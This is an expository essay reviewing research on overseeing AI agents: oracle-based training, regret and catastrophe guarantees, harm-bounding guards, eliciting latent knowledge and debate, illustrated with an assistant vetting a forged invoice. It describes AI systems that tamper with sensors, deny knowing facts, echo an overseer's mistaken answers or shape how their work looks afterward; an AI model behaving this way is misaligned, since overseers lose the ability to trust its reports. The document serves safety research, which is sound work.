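Much recent work on language-model agents uses another model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues trained small models to fix problems in real software. A larger teacher model took some of the turns, fewer as training went on, and labeled every turn with what it would have done. The two students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, beating the best other training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, the gains were only one and three tasks, so the advantage is probably real but modest. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts each task and the expert model takes over at a random turn, without being told that another model did the earlier work.

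Robotics researchers have extended the idea behind the Blocker. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to give control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) is the work closest to Christiano's scheme. It studies decision models, which answer a question by choosing among given options and assigning each a probability, so they are oracles in the sense used here. One of them, JEV, completed only 42.9% of tasks in ALFWorld, a household world described in text, when it chose the actions itself. It often did the easiest part of a task first. For instance, when told to put a heated mug on a table, it would put the mug there without heating it. When the researchers removed the table from the instruction, JEV gave most of its probability to heating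 the mug, so it was able to choose that step.

The researchers then used JEV to train a small language model. The model attempted the tasks, and JEV scored each action given a record of the whole attempt. With this training, the model completed 82.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% when it trained only on whether each attempt succeeded.

The results depended heavily on how the question was worded, and asking whether each action had helped worked best. When the researchers instead asked whether the task would succeed after the action, the small model completed only 69.3% of tasks. If the whole attempt is visible, the answer to that question is the same for every action in it, so useful and useless actions got nearly the same score.

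An oracle may therefore be more useful for scoring finished work than for choosing actions during the task, at least when the task has a clear goal. But those scores are a form of approval given in hindsight, so an agent trained on them may learn to influence how its work looks afterwards.

Labels from a model are also cheap. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model annotates 128 attempts at household tasks for about $0.20. When the model annotated only failed attempts, the number of calls per training step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved.

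Human judgments take far more work to collect. *OSReward* (2026) is a set of human verdicts for testing automated judges of computer-using agents. To produce the verdicts, people read every screenshot, thought and action. Reusing human work can save labour. In *HaPRL* (2026), a person answered 1,104 questions about images while software recorded where she looked. In every training run, a model compares the agent's steps with these same records.

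| Work | Who judges | What they judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | a person | actions in Tetris | about 15 minutes, after 10 of practice |
| Saunders and colleagues | a person | every frame of an Atari game | 4.5 hours |
| *OSReward* | people | whole attempts at computer tasks | about 800 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | a model | every action in an attempt | $22–30 per training run |
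| *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | a model | attempts at household tasks | about $40 per 200-step run |

At $25 an hour, the 800 hours would cost $20,000, enough for 500 of the $40 runs. The comparison is rough because the people were building a careful test, while the models were producing training data.

The questions labeled by the language model are also easier than the ones an owner would have to answer. Heating a mug helps to put a hot mug on a table no matter whose mug it is, but whether to pay a familiar supplier into a new account depends partly on the firm's owner, and language models predict particular people poorly. A firm could use the model's labels to teach its assistant routine work, and use the two daily consultations with the owner to review a random sample of the assistant's decisions. Her answers would then show how often the model's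 judgment differs from hers.

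## What is guaranteed about the answers and the actions

Reviewing a random sample of decisions shows how often the oracle's judgment differs from the owner's, but not how much harm the differences do. A wrong answer might lead the agent to send a clumsy email or to transfer the firm's savings to a thief. To guarantee anything about the agent's behaviour, a designer has to show that training produces good answers and that good answers produce good actions. Christiano has a short proof of the second claim. The first is harder to prove, and the usual guarantees allow a few disastrous mistakes.

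### Switching one decision at a time

In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano assumes that the oracle is never predictably worse than some reference human, meaning that we would not expect the human to guess the right answer more often on any distribution of questions. An answer is right if it matches the one the user picks. As in the bridge example, he also assumes that the user picks partly at random, so that the difference in probability between her two possible answers equals the difference in utility between the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

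Let A be the agent that follows the oracle, and let B be any other agent that could do the same job. Suppose we run B and pick at random one of the questions it faces. By Christiano's theorem, if B would achieve a higher expected utility than A, then B's choice is more likely than A's to match the user's answer to that question.

To prove this, suppose the job takes N yes-or-no decisions. Let U_k be the expected utility if B makes the first *k* decisions and A makes the rest, so that U_0 is the utility of A alone and U_N is the utility of B alone. The only difference between U_k and U_(k+1) is who makes decision *k* + 1. If A and B would choose the same action there, they are equally likely to be right and the utility doesn't change. If they would choose different actions, the user's way of answering makes the gap in probability equal to the gap in utility. On average, therefore:

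P(B is right on decision *k* + 1) − P(A is right on decision *k* + 1) = U_(k+1) − U_k

When we add these equations for all N decisions, every intermediate utility cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So the gaps in accuracy add up to U_N − U_0, which is positive if B is the better agent.

Here is the calculation for a job with two decisions.

| Who decides | Expected utility | Gain from the last switch |
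|---|---|---|
| A makes both decisions | 0.5 | – |
| B makes the first, A the second | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B makes both decisions | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If A and B disagree about the first decision, the user picks B's action with probability 0.55 and A's with probability 0.45. The same is true of the second decision. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.1 for each decision, so the firm gains 0.2 in total by using B.

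Suppose B is an agent that follows the reference human's guesses. If B did better than A, the human would beat the oracle on some distribution of questions, and Christiano has assumed that this doesn't happen. So A does at least as well as the human would in its place, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is good enough. It also measures utility by the user's conclusions after deliberation, even if the deliberation went badly.

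A more practical weakness is that the accuracy gaps add up. If A is less accurate than B by an average of 0.01 percentage points over 10,000 decisions, the gaps total 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, the whole range of utility. An assistant that makes 200 decisions a day makes 10,000 in fifty days. The loss could come from thousands of trivial errors, or from one decision that ruins the firm while A matches B on the other 9,999. To keep the total loss over 10,000 decisions below 1% of the range, the average gap would have to be less than one in a million.

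Nobody could measure a gap that small by reviewing decisions. When the user's answers are close to coin tosses, estimating an accuracy with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points requires reviewing about 25 million decisions, which would take nearly 7,000 years at ten a day.

### Almost as good as the best predictor

Training can't produce an oracle that is never wrong, so a guarantee has to compare the oracle with something. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano compares it with a fixed set of predictors, called the comparison class. The class might contain every strategy a living human could carry out, or every formula of some simple type. Regret is the total amount by which the oracle does worse than the best single predictor in the class.

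A batch guarantee applies after training. If the oracle has seen enough examples and receives a new one from the same distribution, it will on average do almost as well as the best predictor in the class. Christiano thinks this guarantee is nearly impossible to apply rigorously to a real system, because cases after training usually come from a different distribution. Forged invoices, for instance, change as thieves learn which ones get paid.

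An online guarantee limits the regret on any sequence of questions, whatever their distribution. To achieve this with a comparison class of N predictors, the oracle starts by giving each a weight of 1/N, and it makes its own prediction by taking the weighted average of theirs. When the owner answers, the oracle multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to her answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Predictors that do badly therefore soon have almost no influence on the oracle's predictions.

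Logarithmic loss makes the regret easy to calculate. If a predictor gave probability *p* to the answer that turned out to be right, its loss is −ln *p*, measured in units called nats. A prediction of 99% costs 0.01 nats, 50% costs 0.69, and 1% costs 4.6. Over a whole sequence, the probability that the oracle gives to the owner's answers is the average of the probabilities that the N predictors give to them. This average is at least 1/N times the best predictor's probability. Taking logarithms gives:

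oracle's total loss ≤ best predictor's total loss + ln N

With 2^20 predictors, or about a million, the regret is at most 20 × ln 2, which is about 13.9 nats. This bound is the same after a hundred questions or a hundred million, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

But a 13.9-nat limit still allows three very bad predictions. Even if the best predictor is always certain and right, the oracle can give the right answer a probability of only 1% three times, because each such prediction loses about 4.6 nats, for a total of 13.8. On a yes-or-no question, it would then be 99% confident in the wrong answer. If the questions are whether to pay three forged invoices, the agent can pay all three without violating the guarantee. The oracle can make milder errors more often. It can give the right answer a probability of half or less up to 20 times, since each time loses at least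 ln 2 nats.

The limit also assumes that the owner answers every question. If she answers a random 1% and the oracle learns only from those, it can make about 100 mistakes for each one she corrects, so the limit of 20 mistakes becomes an expected 2,000. Christiano suggested a rate of 0.001% for counterfactual oversight. At that rate, the limit becomes two million, which is as many decisions as a company's assistants make in two days if they make a million a day.

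Still, learning from the owner's answers has a large advantage over learning from results. Once she answers, the oracle can score every predictor in the class, including those it didn't follow. Christiano points out that this is why the regret grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. An agent that can evaluate a policy only by trying it has to try each one, so its regret generally grows in proportion to the size of the class. With a million policies, it could need a million trials, some of which might involve harmful actions such as paying thieves.

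### Errors saved for the important decisions

A predictor with a good total score can still make a pattern of errors much worse than random ones. Christiano imagines a predictor that is at least as good as any human overall and far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it predicts the detail, and loses a point each time somebody uses it for an important decision, because it then gives a completely wrong answer. Its total score still matches the best human's, so it satisfies the guarantee.

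Small gains on other questions would offset such errors. Suppose the oracle can somehow predict with 99% confidence whether the next invoice will end in an odd or even number of pence, while a human can only assign 50%. Each correct prediction gains the oracle 0.68 nats over the human. On a suspicious payment, the human would give the right answer 90% and the oracle gives it 1%, so the oracle loses 4.5 nats relative to the human. In the total score, seven correct predictions about pence outweigh one disastrous payment.

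Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural and doesn't think a designer should have to defend against it. But a guarantee that permits it doesn't adequately describe what we mean by a good predictor. He proposes adding every simple modification of the predictor to the comparison class. One modification is a team in which a human consults the predictor on most questions but uses her own judgment on the important ones. The team would score much higher than the predictor alone, because it would keep the points for the trivial detail and avoid the terrible decisions. A predictor that has to do nearly as well as the team can't get all the important decisions wrong.

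In the Arbital essay he calls this repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". It is an improvement, because success with pence can no longer mask errors on payments. But the predictor can still have some regret compared with the team, and this regret could again come from the few decisions that matter most.

### When decisions depend on each other

Critics of Christiano's approach also object that the value of an agent's behaviour often isn't the sum of the values of its separate decisions. If an agent writes a program of 1,000 characters and gets each one right with probability 99.9%, the program has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. A single wrong character can stop it from running, and a second error may then do no further harm. Similarly, if two copies of the agent each have to book a café for the same meeting and either of two cafés would be fine, each copy's choice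 looks perfect on its own, but half the time the guests end up in different places.

Christiano responds by having the overseer judge each decision by the difference it makes, given everything else the agent does. In his theorem, the user already compares how the whole job would turn out after each action, so the proof does not require utility to be a sum over decisions.

Even so, judging each decision by the difference it makes can leave an agent stuck. Suppose the firm would benefit from moving to a new bank, but only if the assistant then transfers all the standing payments correctly, which A can't do. Staying with the old bank has a utility of 0.5. A move by B would have a utility of 0.1 if A then handled the payments and 0.9 if B handled them. A is therefore right to stay, given how it would behave after moving. A would go wrong in handling the payments, but it never faces that decision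 because it never makes the move.

The theorem still holds in this case, because its random question comes from those that B faces. But an online guarantee covers only the questions that actually came up, which are the ones A faced. A could answer all of them correctly and still be much worse than B. DAgger has the same limit, since it trains a learner mainly on the situations that the learner reaches. To overcome this limit, somebody has to ask the oracle about situations that the agent avoids, for example by having the owner work through a simulated move to the new bank.

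### Assuming the worst

Some researchers have looked for guarantees about catastrophes rather than average performance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that prepares for bad cases and sometimes lets a mentor decide. The mentor may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent maximizes a reward, which could in principle be a predicted approval rating.

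The agent has a list of possible descriptions of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It selects descriptions from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. Then it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected descriptions.

For example, suppose the odd invoice has an 80% chance of being genuine and a 20% chance of being forged. Paying it earns a reward of 1 if it is genuine and 0 if it is forged, while holding it earns 0.6 either way. If β is 0.75, the agent considers only the world where the invoice is genuine, so it pays. If β is 0.95, the agent has to consider both worlds. The worst-case reward is then 0 for paying and 0.6 for holding, so it holds the invoice.

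The agent decides whether to call the mentor by randomly drawing one description of the world and one of the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities. It then estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of calling the mentor eventually falls to zero and that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would.

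Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance a transfer that empties the firm's account. Let w_E be the prior probability that the agent gives to one particular world, which is exactly like the real one until E happens and in which the reward is zero forever afterwards. Then:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E

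The mentor might still cause E, so this protects the firm only if the mentor can be trusted not to. The proof relies on the fact that no observation before E happens can distinguish the imaginary world from the real one. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same until then, and the real world's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among the worlds the agent considers. Causing E is worthless in that world, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

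Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know what it is, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But a useful guarantee can require a lot of pessimism. If w_E is one in a million, a β of 0.95 gives a lower limit far below zero, which guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Watching the mentor first can help, because it raises the probability the agent gives to the real world. If that probability reached one half and the imaginary world were a thousand times less probable, a β of 0.999995 would be enough for the 99% guarantee.

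The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids being the first to try a harmless improvement. Once E has happened, the theorem gives no protection against it happening again. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one earns twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time, so it doesn't simply copy its mentor.

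These guarantees require the real world to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can extend the list to include every world a computer could simulate, but then no real computer can do the calculation. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Research on learning with a mentor has since produced guarantees that hold without a complete list of possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole job. With 10,000 decisions that are each 99.99% safe, the product is about 37%.

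Ordinary online learning aims for total regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. This is too weak for catastrophes, because one catastrophe in a million steps adds very little to the average. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret itself to go to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. The agent should therefore be almost as likely as the mentor to finish the job without a catastrophe. They also require that the fraction of steps on which the agent consults the mentor goes to zero.

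The first result is that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor about only a small share of cases. Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is zero at the edges and at most 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent faces a million random cases and asks about only 1,000 of them, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong about half the time, and the small risks add up until its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000. The mentor has no risk, because it knows the safe action in every section.

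To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known set that isn't too complicated to learn. They measure the set's complexity with two standard quantities, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of cases can force on the best learner, provided some policy in the set is always right. For a set of 2^20 policies, it is at most 20, the same number as before. If only the VC dimension is limited, the cases must also be random enough that no adversary can pick each one exactly.

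They also assume "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor did in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. For any two cases *x* and *x*′, using the mentor's action for *x*′ in case *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between *x* and *x*′. L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy, much like the oracle with its million predictors, and uses the weights to propose an action. Before acting, it looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor showed it that action. If that case is further away than a threshold ε, it asks. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep learning. Each remaining mistake then costs at most Lε, which gives a simple limit on the additional risk:

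additional risk ≤ L × ε × (expected number of mistakes)

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 2,000 mistakes, as with the owner who answers 1% of the questions. A threshold of 0.00001 keeps the additional risk below 2%, but the agent has to ask about enough cases that nearly every new case is close to one it has already asked about. This takes around 100,000 questions if cases differ in one respect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and around ten billion if they differ in two.

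*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves the limit in this form and chooses the threshold so that both the regret and the share of steps with a question shrink as T grows. Apart from constants and logarithms, both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions in which cases differ. The table gives the size of this factor.

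| Dimensions | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed to bring it down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^22 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10^202 |

Invoices differ from one another in far more than ten respects, so the numerical values of these limits are useless for an office assistant. The limits describe the worst case, and real invoices vary less than that. They still show that safe learning is possible in principle under the stated assumptions.

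The main result in this later work by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must do a job well, as well as avoid disaster, when their actions permanently change what happens next. No agent can guarantee this without help. For example, if one of two untried doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent cannot tell which to open. Earlier work often avoided the problem by judging an agent only on how well it did in the situation it had got itself into, so an agent that had ruined everything could still count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks questions.

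Local generalization depends heavily on what counts as similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a description that records size as a single number puts 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together when they should be far apart. The forged invoice raises the same problem, because it matches the genuine ones in supplier, work and layout and differs in a few digits of the bank account. It would be familiar by most ordinary measures of similarity, so the agent would pay without asking. The agent doesn't have to know the right description, but its measure of distance has to agree with that description.

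The agent might also have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, so the agent does nothing when a case looks unfamiliar. The average regret still goes to zero if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the bound on regret again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. Abstaining suits an assistant that can hold a strange invoice until somebody looks at it, but not a car in the fast lane, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

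### The most worrying plausible theory

An oracle can also act as a guard that blocks another system's actions, like the classifiers that check coding agents. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guard could limit the true probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown.

The guard considers a set of theories, one of which is right. An average of their forecasts can be far too low if the right theory is outweighed by others that predict less harm. Using the highest forecast would be safe, but some theory will predict harm from almost any action. The guard therefore multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the forecast of the theory with the highest product.

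Here are made-up numbers for paying the odd invoice.

| Theory | Probability now | Predicted harm | Product now | Probability after the call | Product after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |
| A thief sent the invoice | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.1881 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Something else is badly wrong | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

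Before anybody calls the supplier, the average forecast of harm is about 20%, but the thief theory has the highest product and its forecast is 99%, so the guard blocks the payment. After the call, the theory that the supplier changed banks has the highest product. Its forecast is 0.1%, so the guard allows the payment.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the forecast chosen this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The data must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, the theories must form a list that can be numbered, and the true theory must start with a probability above zero. The proof works because the true theory ends up with nearly all of the probability, but it doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the thief had also answered the supplier's telephone, the true theory would be the one with a probability of 0.0005, and the guard's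 forecast of 0.1% would be badly wrong.

They also study data that are not independent, which is the normal case for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The argument that Cohen and Hutter use about the real world's probability gives a limit here. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory never falls below δ times its starting probability. It follows that:

true probability of harm ≤ (highest product) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

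Suppose δ is 1% and the true theory started with a probability of one in a million. The guard could then certify that an action has less than a 1% chance of causing harm only if the highest product were below one in ten billion. A test that strict would block nearly every action.

If the true theory isn't on the list, the probability settles on whichever theories fit the data best. These may predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about the rare event that causes harm. The experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* use toy settings where a computer can calculate the probabilities exactly. The paper presents the results as a step towards a practical guard and leaves open how to estimate the probabilities in a real system and how to represent harm.

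### What a language model lacks

A language model does not meet most of these assumptions. Christiano's theorem assumes an oracle that is never predictably worse than a person on any kind of question. The models in Pochampally's tests were sensitive to wording, so anyone who knows which wordings cause trouble can pick questions that a person would answer better.

Online guarantees apply to systems that keep learning from corrections. Developers usually train a language model and then run it unchanged for months, so an assistant can repeat one mistake at thousands of firms before the next version. Christiano has argued that neural networks seem to achieve something like low regret in practice if developers keep retraining them on new cases. This may well be true on average, but it doesn't provide a number like 13.9 nats, because nobody knows which comparison class a large network can match.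 Retraining also comes too late if the assistant has already made a payment that nobody can recover.

The Bayesian results require an explicit set of theories, each with a probability. A language model gives a single probability that combines whatever it has learned, so a guard can't extract the most worrying plausible theory from that number. Developers could ask the model to list possible explanations and rate each one, or put the same question to several models and act on the most alarming answer. Either would probably catch some bad payments. But the model's list may omit the true explanation, and models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same things.

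The results on asking for help fit current practice better, since an assistant can ask its owner and software can measure how unusual an invoice looks. But language models typically represent a text as a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far too many for the limits to be meaningful. The mentor also has to be safe. Regret only measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor, so an agent could perfectly match a mentor as careless as the paid testers in Anthropic's study and still cause a catastrophe.

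A designer can make one assumption true without improving the oracle, namely that the loss from any single mistake is limited. Suppose a long run of clean reviews has convinced the owner that the error rate on payments is below about 0.08%. If the assistant makes 2,500 payments a year, she should expect at most two bad ones, as long as the payments stay similar to those she reviewed. Without a cap, a single bad payment could empty the account. If the bank refuses any payment above £500 that she hasn't signed herself, the expected loss is at most £1,000 a year. She would also need a daily limit, because a thief who knows about the cap can send ten small invoices.

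## Questions the overseer cannot answer correctly

A cap on payments protects the firm only if the owner rejects the bad payments that reach her for signature. If a forgery fools her, she will sign it. The oracle may have evidence that she lacks, but it was trained on her answers, which include no corrected mistakes.

### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose the thief has also taken over the supplier's telephone line, so when the owner calls, the person who answers confirms the new account. After a few hours with the file, she would put the chance that the invoice is genuine at 95%. The oracle has trained on many thousands of invoices, and the wording and timing of this one match a pattern found almost only in forgeries, which makes the chance 3%.

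The agent asks the oracle whether the invoice is genuine and uses the answer to rate its options. Paying the invoice is worth 1 if it is genuine and 0 if it is forged. Holding it is worth 0.6 either way. The oracle may have learned either of two rules.

| Rule | Chance that the invoice is genuine | Value of paying | Value of holding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 3% | 0.03 | 0.6 | Hold |
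| Give the owner's answer | 95% | 0.95 | 0.6 | Pay |

If the oracle trained on 1,000 invoices and the owner was right about all of them, both rules fit her answers equally well. If three forgeries of this kind fooled her, the data favour the wrong rule. For each of the three, an oracle that reweights its predictions after each answer would multiply the truthful rule's weight by 0.03 and the wrong rule's by 0.95. Together, the three answers would make the truthful rule about 32,000 times less likely relative to the wrong one than before.

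Rewording the question doesn't solve this. The agent can ask how the owner would rate the payment "if she understood the situation", but her actual ratings reflect only the understanding she has. On Arbital, Christiano grants that a predictor trained on questions with known answers might also do well on the rest, but he doubts that anyone can state a property of the predictor that would ensure this without making unappealing assumptions. Testing doesn't help either, because a case that could reveal the difference between the true answer and the overseer's answer could also have been included in the training data.

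### The diamond and the camera

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

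The proposed remedy is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter could work in two ways. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among the points inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. When the video shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

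The first training strategy in the report uses easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault. People can follow everything it does, and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to notice. Developers train the reporter on these people's answers and hope it will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow. This is plausible, since the predictor already models what is going on and the reporter only has to translate it. But a human simulator gives the same answers as an honest reporter in every easy case, so both get the same training score. Christiano and colleagues count the strategy as a failure because they want a method that works in the worst case. They don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator.

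*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the counterexample into two theorems about systems that choose optimally no matter how the environment changes. In the paper, an answer is honest if it reports what the system considers most probable.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn how they arise, every such system ends up giving the evaluator's answers.
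- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers.

The second theorem applies to training that doesn't favor any one system among those that perform equally well, and it doesn't give a probability. Real training does favor some systems, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Honesty might be the simpler pattern, since an honest oracle doesn't need a model of the owner's mistakes. But it does need a way to translate its own concepts into hers, which could be more complicated than a model of her mistakes.

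### Getting models to report what they know

Language models can use a fact without reporting it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write replies that fit a female user but to deny knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was to write the first words of a reply and let the model continue.

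*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics, a more natural case than a secret planted by researchers. The models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but sometimes give correct ones, so they have the knowledge. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model spotted the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, but none removed every falsehood. The researchers could measure this because they had a list of facts, which an owner who has been fooled would not have.

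Another approach avoids human answers altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of examples as true or false, and search for the labels that score highest on

score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards labels that follow a single concept the model already has. The second excludes sets of labels that break simple logical rules, such as calling two different answers to the same sum true. The model then trains on its own labels.

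Wen and colleagues tried this on the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written, at which models are much better than people. Their method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels, while people were 60% accurate. The method did no better than chance at picking the better of two poems when "better" meant mentioning the sun, because nothing about poetry would lead a model to that preference. This suggests that the method could help the office assistant judge whether an invoice is forged, since forgery is a common concept, but not what the owner's personal tastes are.

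The method finds a concept that stands out to the model, which may not be truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that takes less compute, along with other techniques. When they added a note to maths problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. An oracle that labels invoices this way might therefore label them by whether the owner believes they are genuine, instead of whether they are.

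A second difficulty is that forgeries are rare. Canavan and colleagues had models rank computer commands from safe to malicious after seeing sets of examples in which 99% or 100% were safe. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one technique, which trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. These were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so stronger models may do better. But where nobody knows the right answers, developers may not notice that a technique has failed until the failure does serious damage.

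In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed human answers but tell the model how flawed they are. In their test, the model judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum is right. Each prompt states the evaluator's suggestibility, a number from 0.5 to 1.5. The model's reward for agreeing with a wrong answer equals that number, while its reward for correctly rejecting the answer is always 1. After training, the researchers tell the model that the evaluator's suggestibility is zero, a value not used in training.

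Models trained this way agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description. Three of the nine runs barely improved. The test was also fairly easy, because the truthful answer already earned more whenever suggestibility was below 1. In a second test, the researchers trained models on politically slanted articles. Describing the slant raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the share was 82.0% for the same model without any of this training.

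A developer could use this idea to train an oracle on ratings marked "after ten seconds" and "after three hours", then ask it for the rating that somebody who knew everything the oracle has learned would give. This extrapolates much further than going from a suggestibility of 0.5 to zero, and nobody could check the result.

### Helping the overseer

The other remedy is to give the overseer more of the information the system has. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, who observes. The operator supplies the answers used in training. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses and the operator uses one, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss the tampering, and a reporter that imitates the observer will get the answer wrong in training. But a reporter can avoid such errors by checking for everything a person could think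 of, and it will still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

Christiano's online-learning scheme on Arbital lets the overseer get help from the oracle. Before she scores an answer, she can ask the oracle further questions one level down. At level 0, she gets no help.

She might ask at level 3 whether to pay the invoice. While reviewing the answer, she asks at level 2 whether anything suggests that the account isn't the supplier's. While reviewing that, she asks at level 1 which other invoices named the account, and at level 0 whether two account numbers match. She can check the last answer by looking at the two numbers.

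To keep the work manageable, the overseer reviews the answer to only one of her further questions, chosen at random. If she asks ten further questions at each review and the top level is 4, checking every answer would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 reviews, while following one random path takes five. Because any answer might be reviewed, the oracle is trained to give good answers at every level.

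The scheme depends on how she reviews, and Christiano suggests several methods. One is to reward a second AI for finding problems. It might discover that somebody redirected the supplier's telephone line the day before the owner rang. She couldn't have guessed this, but she can confirm it with the telephone company. Similarly, a person can't check a large program line by line but may be able to check one bug that another system has found. A third AI may need to check the second's work, so the method succeeds only if the chain eventually reaches work simple enough for a person to judge.

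Comparing two actions is often easier than scoring one. The overseer can ask what the agent could have done instead, and give a high score only if the agent's action seems nearly as good or better. Suppose the invoice is for £10,000 and the oracle suggests visiting the supplier's office. Even if the owner is 95% sure that the invoice is genuine, paying it has an expected loss of £500. She doesn't need to know who sent the invoice to see that an hour's drive is better.

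When the overseer can't judge a proposal directly, she can listen to an argument about it. A single system arguing for its own plan might persuade her even if the plan is bad, so Christiano prefers to have a second system argue against it. He would use the same AI on both sides so that neither is the better debater. If one side claims that the bank account is ten years old and the other says it is a week old, she only has to settle that point. He would also break the argument into claims that she can test as predictions. Finding a good argument may take a system longer than finding a good action, but this matters little if arguments are rarely needed.

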